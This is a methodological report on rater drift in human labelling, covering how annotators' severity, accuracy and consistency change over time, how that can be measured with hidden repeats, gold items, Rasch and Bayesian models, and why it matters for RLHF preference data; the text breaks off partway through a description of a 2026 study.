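# How Raters' Judgments Change as They Label: Learning, Fatigue, Recent Items and Reviewer Feedback

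## What does it mean for a rater to drift?

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how one person would judge the same piece of work. A rater may be an examiner who marks essays or a crowdworker who flags abusive comments. Researchers who study school examinations have written about drift since at least 1980. Drift also matters to developers of AI systems, because they train models on labels that people produce over weeks or months of repetitive work.

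A rater who decides whether online comments are harmful reads a rude comment about a politician in week one and labels it harmless. In week eight she sees the same comment again and labels it harmful. She may have learned something from the guidelines or from reading two thousand other comments. She may be tired. The comments just before this one may have been so mild that it stood out. A quality reviewer, whose job is to check raters' work and tell them what to change, may have corrected her on a similar comment in week five. Or her standards may not have changed, and the comment is so close to her border between the two labels that she would have called it harmful on another morning in week one.

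*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a real case of this. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert cut the texts in much the same places each time but gave many passages a different function. The expert had written the scheme, so unfamiliar categories cannot be the reason. The changes also don't look like pure chance, because in two of the three myths the expert tended to begin the same function one step earlier or later than before. One reader and three runs per myth are too few to establish the cause.

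Rater drift is a change over time in the probability that a rater gives an item a particular label, as distinct from chance variation in her labels. Suppose that in week one the rater has a 0.7 probability of calling the comment harmful. If that probability stays at 0.7, she has not drifted, but two independent labels she gives the comment will still differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A pair of contradictory labels is therefore weak evidence of drift.

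Even many changed labels don't necessarily show that a rater has drifted. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 crowdworkers to label the same texts again after two weeks, on four language tasks. They chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, and the workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. On a two-label task, a rater with an 85% chance of choosing one label and a 15% chance of choosing the other for each text would repeat about as many of her labels (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745) without drifting.

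In this report, rater drift means a change in how one person rates. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) defines it more broadly, as any change in scoring between two occasions, and its method applies equally when a computer program does the second scoring. The distinction matters because if the harshest raters leave a project, labels become more lenient on average even though no individual rater's judgment has changed.

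### Four things that can change

In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) looked for changes in how severely and accurately people scored an American school examination, and in how they used the scale's categories. A rater's consistency can also change.

Severity is how harshly a rater scores compared with others who judge the same work. An examiner who gives an essay 4 out of 6 in the first week and 3 in the last, and by then scores all the other essays about a point lower too, has become more severe. A rater of comments becomes more severe by calling more of them harmful. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, reports that specialists generally consider differences in severity the most pervasive and damaging rater effect.

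Accuracy is how closely a rater's labels match the correct ones, which in practice are labels that experts have agreed on. Items with such labels are called gold items. Suppose the rater of comments gets 80 of 100 gold items right in week one and 92 in week eight, and in both weeks half her errors are too harsh and half are too lenient. Her accuracy has improved, but her severity hasn't changed.

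Consistency is how well a rater reproduces her own labels. Suppose an examiner scores 50 essays twice within a week and gives 45 of them the same score both times. Two months later she repeats the exercise, and only 35 scores match. Her consistency has fallen, even if her average score hasn't changed. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this kind of consistency "stability", a term from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, and points out that an unstable rater will also agree less with colleagues and with any outside standard. A stable rater can still disagree with them, because she may make the same mistake every time.

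A rater's use of the categories can change while their average score stays the same. For example, someone who scores answers from 1 to 5 may give many 1s and 5s at first but almost only 2s, 3s and 4s after a month, with a mean of 3 both times. Eckes calls the habit of scoring around the midpoint central tendency.

These forms of drift can occur separately in real raters. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed the 2002 scoring of that same American examination and found some raters whose accuracy changed as the scoring went on and others whose use of the categories changed. But one form can also produce another. Growing harsher makes a rater less accurate if she was about right before, but more accurate if she was too lenient. A supervisor who sees only a falling accuracy score therefore cannot tell whether the rater has moved her threshold or has begun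 to label carelessly.

### From the next item to the next year

On the shortest time scale, a rater's judgments change from one item to the next. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) describes an experiment in which raters called a tweet hateful less often when a more hateful tweet came just before it. This is a sequence effect, an influence of the preceding items or labels on the current judgment. It may be gone a minute later, so it is a borderline case of drift. But it can still lead a rater to label the same item differently on different days, and the effect of a long run of mild items could be mistaken for a change in the rater's standard.

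Fatigue is an obvious possible cause of drift within a working session. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and four of them attributed honest mistakes to fatigue. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, used "rater drift" only for a progressive departure from shared criteria within one scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability".

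Later writers dropped that division. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes drift over several hours or days and notes that some raters hold steady while others change gradually, a pattern the paper's statistical model uses. Over weeks, months and years, raters can accumulate experience and feedback. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that on subjective tasks, "your affinity with the data and your understanding of the construct will change."

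Drift on one timescale can easily look like drift on another. Suppose a rater grows harsher every afternoon and recovers overnight. If we compare her labels from a Monday morning in week one with those from a Friday afternoon in week eight, she will seem to have drifted over two months. If we average her labels by day instead, we will miss the afternoon change.

Averaging over raters also hides how much each one varies. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) followed 1,329 raters of school tests and found no common trend in accuracy over the days of scoring, although individual raters varied significantly from one response to the next and from day to day.

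### Agreement, and the drift it misses

Projects usually judge their raters by agreement. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same label to the same item, and intra-rater agreement is how often one rater gives the same label to the same item at two times. A plain percentage flatters both, because two sets of labels will match now and then by luck. Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction, is

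κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share that luck alone would produce, given how often each label occurs in each set. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck.

Here are two invented raters who each label 100 comments in week one and the same 100 again in week eight.

| | Rater P | Rater Q |
|---|---|---|
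| Harmful both times | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless both times | 65 | 65 |
| Harmless, then harmful | 15 | 10 |
| Harmful, then harmless | 5 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 62% | 62.5% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Rater P called 20 comments harmful in week one and 30 in week eight. We would therefore expect 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62 of the labels to match by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47. Rater Q has the same kappa, which measures how much the labels changed but not in which direction. Each rater changed 20 labels. Fifteen of P's changes went towards "harmful", and 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 4 times in 100, so P has probably become more severe. Q's changes favoured neither direction, and Q may just be undecided about those comments.

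Rare labels cause a different problem, because kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives the example of a batch of 100 posts, one of them hateful. If one rater marks that post and the other marks nothing, they agree on 99 posts but their kappa is 0.

Subject to those cautions, the expert in the Sumerian study agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the myth, and with their own earlier decisions about where segments began at 0.47 to 0.73. Raters seem more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, no score differed from the first by more than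 one point. Different raters agreed with each other much less. But agreement within one point is a lenient test for drift, because a rater who had become one point harsher on every pair would pass it.

Raters can drift together and still agree closely with each other. Suppose P and Q labeled the same 100 comments in week one and again in week eight. In week one both marked the same 20 as harmful, and in week eight both marked those 20 and the same 10 more. Their kappa with each other would be 1 both times, even though a tenth of the labels had changed. A shared reviewer or a news story that everyone followed could cause this. Harvey and colleagues note that raters can agree because they all misread a concept in the same way, and Eckes warns that high consensus can occur with low accuracy.

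Abercrombie and colleagues expected few cases where raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. They thought such cases could arise from systematic errors or from shifts in public values, such as those after the #MeToo movement, and found the pattern in 9% of their texts. Shared changes like this seem more likely on a project where one reviewer corrects everybody.

*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) defines drift as an interaction between rater and time, meaning that time affects some raters differently from others. Taken literally, this definition excludes a panel whose raters all grow harsher by the same amount. This report counts that change as drift, but detecting it requires a fixed outside standard, such as gold items.

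Many projects would miss even the drift that raters do not share. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes saving time and money by having all raters label the same data only until they have established their agreement, after which each may work alone on a separate portion. From then on, there are no overlapping labels to compare. Self-agreement could still reveal drift, but hardly anyone measures it. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it.

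### Labels that compare two answers

Much of the human labelling behind today's chatbots consists of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers, A and B, that a language model has given to the same request, and records which is better as a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952: P(A preferred) = s(r_A − r_B), where s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A, measured in units called logits. Training adjusts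 the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible. Because the formula has no term for the rater or the date, the usual method treats all labels as draws from one fixed preference. A choice from week one counts exactly as much as a choice from week eight, and if a rater's standard changed in between, the reward model learns a blend of the old and new standards.

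## How can a change in the rater be told from a change in the work?

People checking for drift will probably look first at a weekly average, such as the share of gold items raters get right or the share of comments they call harmful. These averages can move even if no rater's judgment has changed, because raters leave, the items get harder, managers rewrite the guidelines, or a rater's colleagues change while she stays the same.

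### Averages that move when no rater has changed

Attrition, the loss of raters during a project, can make raters seem to improve when none of them has. Suppose 100 raters start on a project and each rater's accuracy stays the same throughout. Fifty of them get 90% of gold items right and the other fifty get 70%, so the average is 80%. By week eight, 10 of the more accurate raters and 40 of the less accurate ones have left, perhaps because the project sends less work to people with low scores. The average is now (40 × 90% + 10 × 70%) / 50 = 86%, six points higher.

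Researchers can correct for this by comparing the remaining raters' work with the same raters' earlier work. The same 50 people also averaged 86% in week one, so the improvement disappears. But people who stay may differ from those who leave. If raters tend to quit once they become bored and careless, a study of those who remain will underestimate how much raters deteriorate. In the two-week study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 30 crowdworkers began the first task, but the published figures come from the 16 who finished both rounds of all four tasks. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, describe a worse case, an earlier study that reported changes in examiners' severity over three years. Few examiners had taken part throughout, and the study compared one year's group with another's. Zupanc and Štrumbelj conclude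 that it provides no evidence about long-term drift within a person. The same problem affects long-running work on online labour markets, such as the Mechanical Turk jobs that Hata and colleagues studied.

A change in the mix of items can also look like a change in the rater. Suppose a rater consistently gets 95% of easy comments right and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of her comments are easy in week one, her accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If only 40% are easy in week eight, it is 80%. She would have scored 80% on the same batch in week one, but the drop could be mistaken for fatigue. This could easily happen on a project that gives its hardest items to its most experienced raters. The mix can also affect her judgments through sequence effects, so a change in the mix doesn't rule out a change in the rater.

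Revised guidelines are meant to change labels. Suppose that from week five the project counts insults to politicians as harmful. A rater who follows the new rule will give some old comments new labels. It is more useful to treat this as a change in the task than as drift, although it fits the literal definition of drift. The new labels should begin on a known date, affect everyone who read the new rule, and mostly concern comments about politicians. If her labels for other comments shift in the same week, the new rule explains the shift less well, although it may have made her more alert to insults in general. The project also has to update its gold labels, or her measured accuracy will fall when she follows the new rule.

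The last of these problems is that the comparison group may itself be drifting. Severity is usually measured against other raters, so a shift they all share can look like a change in the work. Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed 38,910 essays from Slovenia's school-leaving examination, marked by 221 teachers over five years. In their model, the quality a marker perceives is the essay's true quality plus the marker's bias plus random error. If we subtract two points from every marker's bias and add two points to every essay's quality, the model predicts the same scores. To get a single answer, they require the biases to add up to zero.

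They defend this by arguing that it makes little sense to call the consensus of all the raters biased. That seems reasonable for grading one year's candidates, who all face the same panel. But it rules out in advance any drift the whole panel shares. If all the markers became two points harsher between two years, fitting a model of this kind to each year separately would make the essays appear to have got worse. The results for individual markers would be misleading too. Suppose nine of ten markers become one point harsher and the tenth doesn't change. Measured against the group's average, the nine have become 0.1 points harsher and the tenth has become 0.9 points more lenient.

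Comparing raters with senior raters doesn't necessarily help. Zupanc and Štrumbelj point out that no evidence shows senior raters are unbiased or much more reliable than others. If we treat senior raters' scores as the truth, we count their random errors against the raters we are checking.

### Showing the same item again

The most direct test is to give a rater an item she has already labelled, without telling her. The rater and the item are the same, so neither attrition nor a harder batch can explain a different label, though chance or a new guideline still can. It helps to count how many labels changed in each direction, as the example of the invented raters P and Q showed.

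Memory is a bigger problem, because a rater who recognises an item may just repeat her old answer. Suppose again that a rater's probability of calling each comment in a set harmful stays at 0.7. If she has forgotten all the comments, she will repeat 58% of her labels. If she remembers half of them and repeats those labels, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 58% = 79%. Her agreement with herself could therefore fall from 79% to 58% as she forgets, without any drift.

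Waiting longer before repeating an item makes the rater less likely to remember it but gives her standard more time to change, and researchers have no established practice for how long to wait. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers on language technology that reported intra-rater agreement. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Where the wait was longer, it ranged from a few minutes to a year. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation, so for most other labelling tasks there is hardly any evidence about how stable raters are.

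Two of the 56 papers tested how the wait before relabeling affects a rater's consistency. One compared waits of a week, two weeks and a month on matching words between a text and its translation, and the other compared waits of a few minutes to a few days on a rating task. In both, raters were less consistent after longer waits. Either fading memory or drift would produce this result. Continuing to test the raters could separate the two. If only memory was involved, agreement should level off once a rater has forgotten the items, whereas continuing drift should keep moving her labels in one direction.

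Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own experiment. Each of the four tasks had 50 texts.

| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

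The raters agreed with themselves only a little more often than with each other. Consistency was also similar across raters, with the least consistent repeating 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%. An earlier study of hate speech over a comparable period found 74.5%. The raters here would probably have been more consistent on an ordinary batch, because earlier raters had disagreed about the texts they labelled.

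### Gold items, random order and fresh raters

Gold items scattered through a project can reveal drift that the whole panel shares. For this to work, the gold items in week eight must be as hard as those in week one. Project managers can arrange this by assigning the items to weeks at random. The gold items must also look like ordinary items, since a rater who recognises a test may take more care over it.

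But detecting a small change in one rater takes many gold items. If a rater's accuracy is steady at 80% and she gets 20 gold items a week, her weekly score will have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, a project would need about 1,100 different gold items in each of the two periods. Few projects can give each rater that many, so they pool results across raters instead, which brings back the problem of attrition.

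Random order controls for the item mix with no extra work. If a computer shuffles the items, a rater's first hundred and last hundred should be about equally hard, so a large difference in how she labels them suggests that she has changed. A separate random order for each rater is better still, because each item then comes early for some people and late for others, and we can compare labels for the same item at different points in the work. If everyone sees the items in the same order, as in data that Beck and colleagues analysed, we can't separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its content.

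Giving each rater a separate random order also reveals drift that all the raters share. If everybody grows harsher, a given essay will tend to get lower marks from the people who read it on the last day than from those who read it on the first. This comparison doesn't require gold items. But random order can't show why the raters changed, because practice and tiredness both increase as raters move through their items. And a project that labels comments as they arrive can't shuffle comments from week one with those from week eight.

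Such a project can bring in new raters. Suppose that in week eight it gives 200 comments from week one to both its experienced raters and a group of newcomers, who receive the same training that the experienced raters had at the start. The table shows the share of comments that each group calls harmful in two hypothetical outcomes.

| | Experienced raters, week 1 | Experienced raters, week 8 | Fresh raters, week 8 |
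|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Outcome B | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Outcome A suggests that working on the project changed the experienced raters. In outcome B, people who had never worked on the project reached the same new standard, so the cause is more likely something outside it, such as a news story that changed what people find offensive. Both conclusions assume that the newcomers resemble the original raters. If the project now recruits in another country or pays less, the two groups may differ for that reason alone. Fresh raters also can't show which of the experienced raters changed, unless many of them label the same items.

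### Measuring severity in logits

When raters share only some of their items, a statistical model can combine the overlapping scores. The usual choice for examinations is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre described in 1989. It gives the log-odds of a score of k compared with the next lower score, k − 1:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − β − d_k

Here θ is the ability of the person who wrote the answer, δ is the difficulty of the question, β is the severity of the rater, and d_k is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. All four are in logits. To find the probability of each score, we add up the right-hand side over all the steps needed to reach it, raise e to that sum, and divide the result by the total of these results for all possible scores. The lowest score needs no steps, so its sum is 0.

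Suppose an essay that gets either a 3 or a 4 is equally likely to get each. The right-hand side is then 0. If the rater becomes 0.5 logits more severe, the right-hand side falls to −0.5, and the chance of the 4 drops from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. The effect is milder on a whole scale. For example, on a scale from 1 to 3 with step difficulties of −1 and 1, an essay whose ability exactly offsets the question's difficulty and the rater's severity has a 21% chance of a 1, 58% of a 2 and 21% of a 3. After the same rise in severity, the chances are 33%, 55% and 12%, and the average score falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

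A change of 0.5 logits in severity matters less for clear items, where it might lower a 95% chance of the higher score to 92%. Clear items tend to become gold items because experts agree on them most easily, so a project can miss a change in severity that affects many borderline labels.

The model uses essays marked by more than one examiner to separate harsh examiners from weak essays. If an examiner gives low marks to essays that others mark highly, the model assigns her a high severity. If the others also give those essays low marks, it assigns the essays a low ability. Two examiners can be compared without sharing any essays, as long as a chain of shared essays connects them through other examiners. If one examiner marks only Monday's essays, another marks only Tuesday's, and no such chain connects them, the scores alone can't show whether Tuesday's examiner was harsher or Tuesday's essays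 were worse.

### Severity that depends on the day before

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole job. Uto reviews two ways researchers have extended it. The first adds a term for the time of rating, which shows whether raters became harsher on average but not which raters did. The second gives each rater a separate severity for each day, which does show who changed, but it treats a rater's severity on Tuesday as unrelated to her severity on Monday. With only a few dozen essays a day, the estimates will vary from day to day even for a steady rater.

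Uto links the days together. A rater's severity on day t follows a normal distribution centred on her severity the day before:

β_(r,t) ~ N(β_(r,t−1), σ_r)

Each rater has her own standard deviation σ_r, which measures how much she tends to change from one day to the next. It is near zero for a steady rater and large for one who drifts. The model's prior assumption is that most values of σ_r are small, with a median of about 0.14. When data are scarce, each day's estimate therefore stays close to the previous one unless the scores strongly support a change. As a result, the model may smooth out a real jump, such as one on the day a new guideline arrives.

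To try this on real scores, Uto collected 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters marked all of them on a five-point scale over four days, a quarter each day, in a separate random order for each rater. Five more people were told to mark the essays with a specific bias. One had to grow harsher every day, one had to grow more lenient, one had to alternate, and two had to favour certain scores.

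The model picked up the changes that raters had been told to make. Its severity estimate for the rater told to grow harsher rose from −1.19 on the first day to 0.32 on the last. Because Uto's formula multiplies severity by 1.7, this is a rise of about 2.6 logits, enough to cut the chance of the higher of two scores from 50% to 7%. This shows that the method can detect large, deliberate drift.

Eight of the ten ordinary raters changed very little, staying within about a third of a logit over the four days. Another became steadily more lenient for three days, by about 0.8 logits. The least steady rater became more lenient on the second day, then harsher by about one logit between the second day and the fourth. For that rater, an essay with a 50% chance of getting the higher of two scores on day two would have had a 27% chance on day four.

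Some of these changes may not have been real. In simulations with 100 or 200 essays and ten raters who marked all of them, the typical error in estimating a rater's severity on a given day was 0.14 to 0.24 on Uto's scale. The least steady rater's rise of 0.58 is well above that, but the rises of about 0.2 that Uto reports for two other raters are about the same size as the error, so I would not read much into them.

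Linking the days improved the estimates. In the simulations where every rater marked every essay, it reduced the average error in daily severity from 0.244 to 0.165. When only two raters marked each essay, which is more realistic, the error fell from 0.401 to 0.277. These simulations favour the method, because Uto generated the scores from the same model that was then fitted to them. The real essays are a fairer test. For the ten ordinary raters, linking the days lowered a standard measure of expected prediction error from 3,152 to 3,134. The real raters' severities therefore seem to have carried over from one day to the next, at least in this small group.

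### Tracking accuracy without gold labels

Rasch models measure severity, but many projects mainly need to know how accurate a rater is at the moment. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, proposed a way to estimate this without any gold labels. Their method, a variant of the particle filter, keeps a weighted set of possible values for each rater's current accuracy, such as 70%, 75% and 80%. It updates the weights as new labels arrive and uses the resulting estimates to select whom to ask for the next label.

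In their tests, the method tracked the raters' true accuracy quite well. It also produced better labels than a majority vote of all the raters, with less labelling. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) describes another method that tracks individual raters over time. It is meant for projects where each person labels only a few items and can handle the resulting gaps.

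How well such results apply to real raters depends on what the method assumes. According to *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014), Donmez and colleagues assume that a rater's accuracy follows a random walk, x_t = x_(t−1) + ε_t, in which her accuracy at each step is her accuracy at the previous step plus a random change. The walk's parameters are fixed in advance and are the same for every rater. Jung and colleagues object that the evidence for this assumption came entirely from simulation and that real workers behave differently. They show one crowdworker whose errors became more frequent over time and another whose errors became rarer.

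Their alternative is x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + ε_t, where x is the log-odds that the next label is correct, and c and φ are estimated for each worker. If c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, a worker who starts at x = −1, or 27% correct, tends to improve until x is about 1, or 73% correct. A random walk has no level that it tends toward, so its best forecast for tomorrow is always today's accuracy. I think this objection counts more against using a random walk to predict a rater's future accuracy than against using it to track her current accuracy, because it can follow slow improvement with a short delay. The version by Jung and colleagues also requires knowing which of a worker's past labels were correct, so it loses the main attraction, which is not needing gold labels.

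The more serious weakness appears when raters drift together. Without gold labels, a method has to estimate one rater's accuracy largely by comparing her labels with other people's. Suppose four of five raters gradually start to treat sarcastic abuse as harmless and the fifth keeps to the guidelines. The fifth will disagree with the others more and more often, so a method that relies on agreement will lower its estimate of her accuracy and may stop giving her items to label. A small number of gold items would guard against this.

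### An audit with hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a small project can do to check its own raters. The researchers wanted to know whether readers are annoyed by the phrase "rather than", which has become far more common in papers on language technology. Two of them each labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches on different days. Each saw the items in a separate random order, without knowing which paper or year they came from.

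The two raters suspected that the task itself might make them more irritable, so in each batch they repeated 40 items from early in each rater's order, showing them later under new identifiers. The 80 hidden repeats per rater added only 8% to the work. One rater gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80, and the other on 67.

They also checked the direction of the changes. The first rater's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times. The second rater's changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it. Neither pattern suggests drift, but the test was weak because there were so few changes. Two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

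Each repeated item also came back within its own batch, so the repeats could not reveal a change between the two days. There are signs of such a change. The second rater found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend inside either batch. Zamaraeva and colleagues found this because they also examined how each rater's labels varied with position. The rise is only suggestive, since a test for a trend over the whole job gave a p-value of 0.07. The first rater felt increasingly annoyed, but the share of uses they labelled annoying did not rise overall.

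The authors also protected their main finding, that uses from 2026 annoyed them far more often than uses from 2019, by mixing the two years together. A rater who became more irritable would have been harsher on both years. They also repeated the comparison within each batch. If they had carried some items over from the first batch to the second, they could have checked directly whether the second rater's standard had changed between the two days.

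## What do raters learn as they label, and how does it change their labels?

Suppose a rater of online comments takes 40 seconds per comment in her first hour and 15 seconds by the end of the week. She may have become faster because she no longer has to look up the definitions. She may also have become more skilled and now spot veiled threats she used to miss, although the guidelines always counted threats as harmful. Or she may have changed the rule she applies. After reading hundreds of comments, she may have decided that swearing between friends is harmless, a case the guidelines don't cover.

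A rater who only gets faster gives the same labels as before. If she becomes more skilled, her labels become more accurate, and her score should rise on gold items, which experts have already labelled. If she adopts a new rule, her labels for a whole class of comments shift in one direction, and her score on gold items rises or falls depending on whether the experts would accept the rule. Speed is the easiest of these changes to measure because the labelling software records it, but it reveals little about the other two, since a rater also gets faster when she stops reading carefully.

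Much of what raters learn seems to come from the labelling itself, though they also learn from reviewers. With practice, they may become less influenced by the items they have just seen.

### How quickly raters speed up

Most of the gain in speed comes early. Räbiger (2018), in *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, had 44 students in Germany and Turkey label tweets about the first presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The students decided whether each tweet was relevant, whether it was factual and, if it wasn't, whether it was positive or negative. Each student saw the tweets in random order. To find when they stopped speeding up, Räbiger compared the times for their first few tweets with the times for their last few, and kept enlarging both sets until the difference disappeared. Based on this comparison and on curves fitted to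 the times, the learning phase ended after about 20 tweets for students who had 50 to label, and after about 40 for students who had 150.

Learning the same task took twice as long when raters had more tweets to label, which is odd. Räbiger suspects that the progress bar encouraged closer attention in the short session, where it moved by two percent per tweet. The method may also be partly responsible, because the first 30 and last 30 tweets in a session of 50 share ten tweets, which shrinks the difference between them. Neither number is a constant that other projects can rely on.

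Four of the students labelled 500 tweets over three sessions. After a break of up to a day, they continued at their previous pace. After three or four days, they started slowly again but soon returned to that pace. This is very little data, but it suggests that a rater returning from a long weekend may label slowly at first, as a beginner does.

Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, tested whether people learn a task faster if they get the easy items first. Forty volunteers read tweets about Covid-19 and chose which of six misconceptions each tweet expressed. The researchers controlled the difficulty by varying how similar the five wrong options were to the right one. Everyone began with the same ten tweets, on which the four groups of ten volunteers did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. Each group then labelled the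 same 50 tweets, ordered by a different method. One group got them in random order, and another got them in order from the easiest options to the hardest. The other two orders used difficulty estimates that a real project could obtain. One estimate was how unpredictable the text was to a language model, and the other was the labelling time predicted by a model trained on the volunteer's own earlier times.

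| Order of the 50 tweets | Mean time per tweet | Median time per tweet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 s | 18.2 s | 84.7% |
| By language model's estimate | 23.2 s | 18.6 s | 83.6% |
| By predicted labelling time | 26.4 s | 20.7 s | 83.6% |
| By known difficulty | 21.2 s | 18.0 s | 85.6% |

Ordering the tweets by known difficulty cut the mean labelling time by 22%, and ordering them by the language model's estimate of difficulty cut it by 15%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The median time was about 18 seconds whether the order was random or ran from easy to hard, so the saving came from having fewer tweets that took a minute or more. Lee and colleagues calculated significance as if the 500 labels in each group were independent, although they came from ten people. One or two slow volunteers in the random group could account for much of the difference.

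An easy-first order also makes drift harder to measure than a random order does, because the items get harder as the raters gain experience. A project could limit the easy-first order to a short opening batch and shuffle the rest.

### Getting better at a fixed rule

Researchers need correct labels and items in random order to show that raters' skill has improved. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had both in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They asked 307 people from an online platform to label 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get through. Half the entrances were barrier-free.

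One group received detailed rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A second group received a shorter version that left out the doorstep limit and the handrail. A third group read only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help, which the researchers call a "standard" rather than a rule. Half the people in each group could earn a £3 bonus for accuracy.

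People with the full rules labelled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.8% for those with the incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the standard. The bonus raised accuracy by about two percentage points. People became faster and more accurate as they worked through the images. The images came in random order, so easier images at the end cannot explain the improvement.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the barrier-free entrances, which people already found easier, so it is less clear that they had learned to see barriers. Suppose a rater at first recognises 86% of the barrier-free entrances and 60% of those with barriers, and later 92% and 60%. Her overall accuracy has risen from 73% to 76%, but she still misses as many barriers as before. She now calls 66% of all images barrier-free instead of 63%, so she has also become slightly more lenient.

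Laux and colleagues made the correct labels by applying the full rules. A rater who had read only the standard would therefore count as wrong for accepting a ramp without a handrail, though her instructions never mentioned handrails. For raters in that group, accuracy partly measures how well they guessed a rule they had never seen, and practice alone can't teach them that rule. The eleven-point difference between the standard and the full rules came from three sentences of instructions.

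Räbiger tried to measure reliability without correct labels. For each student, a simple program predicted a tweet's label from the labels the student had given to the most similar tweets. Räbiger trained one version on the student's labels from the learning phase and another on the same number of labels from the end of the session. The later labels gave better predictions at both universities, and Räbiger concluded that students label more reliably once they have learned the task.

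Another possible explanation is that the student had changed her rule by the end of the learning phase. Both versions had to predict labels she gave after that phase, so a change of rule would make her early labels predict the later ones badly even if she had applied her first rule perfectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early and late labels differ, but it can't show whether the early ones were careless or followed a different rule.

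Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, avoided this problem by training and testing within the same phase. They split each student's labels into two phases, the first 25 tweets and the next 25, and tested whether labels for easy tweets trained a better predictor than labels for difficult ones. In the first phase, labels for easy tweets did better in only 13 of 54 comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. In the second phase, they did better in 36 of 54. The researchers suggest that early labels are so noisy that the tweet's difficulty hardly matters. That is plausible, but the 54 comparisons reuse the same students' labels with different settings, so they are much weaker evidence than 54 separate experiments would be.

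### Does labelling make raters more competent?

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this question. Twenty-five people labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and the other fifteen were teachers, parents and adolescents. For each dialogue, they identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. They also described in their own words the speaker's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the likely consequences.

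Each rater spent a week on 30 dialogues, two weeks on about 174 others, and a final week labelling the first 30 again from scratch. Five raters, one from each background, labelled each dialogue, and the repeated part covered 150 dialogues. The raters had some training before they started, and the researchers held a calibration session after the first week to answer questions.

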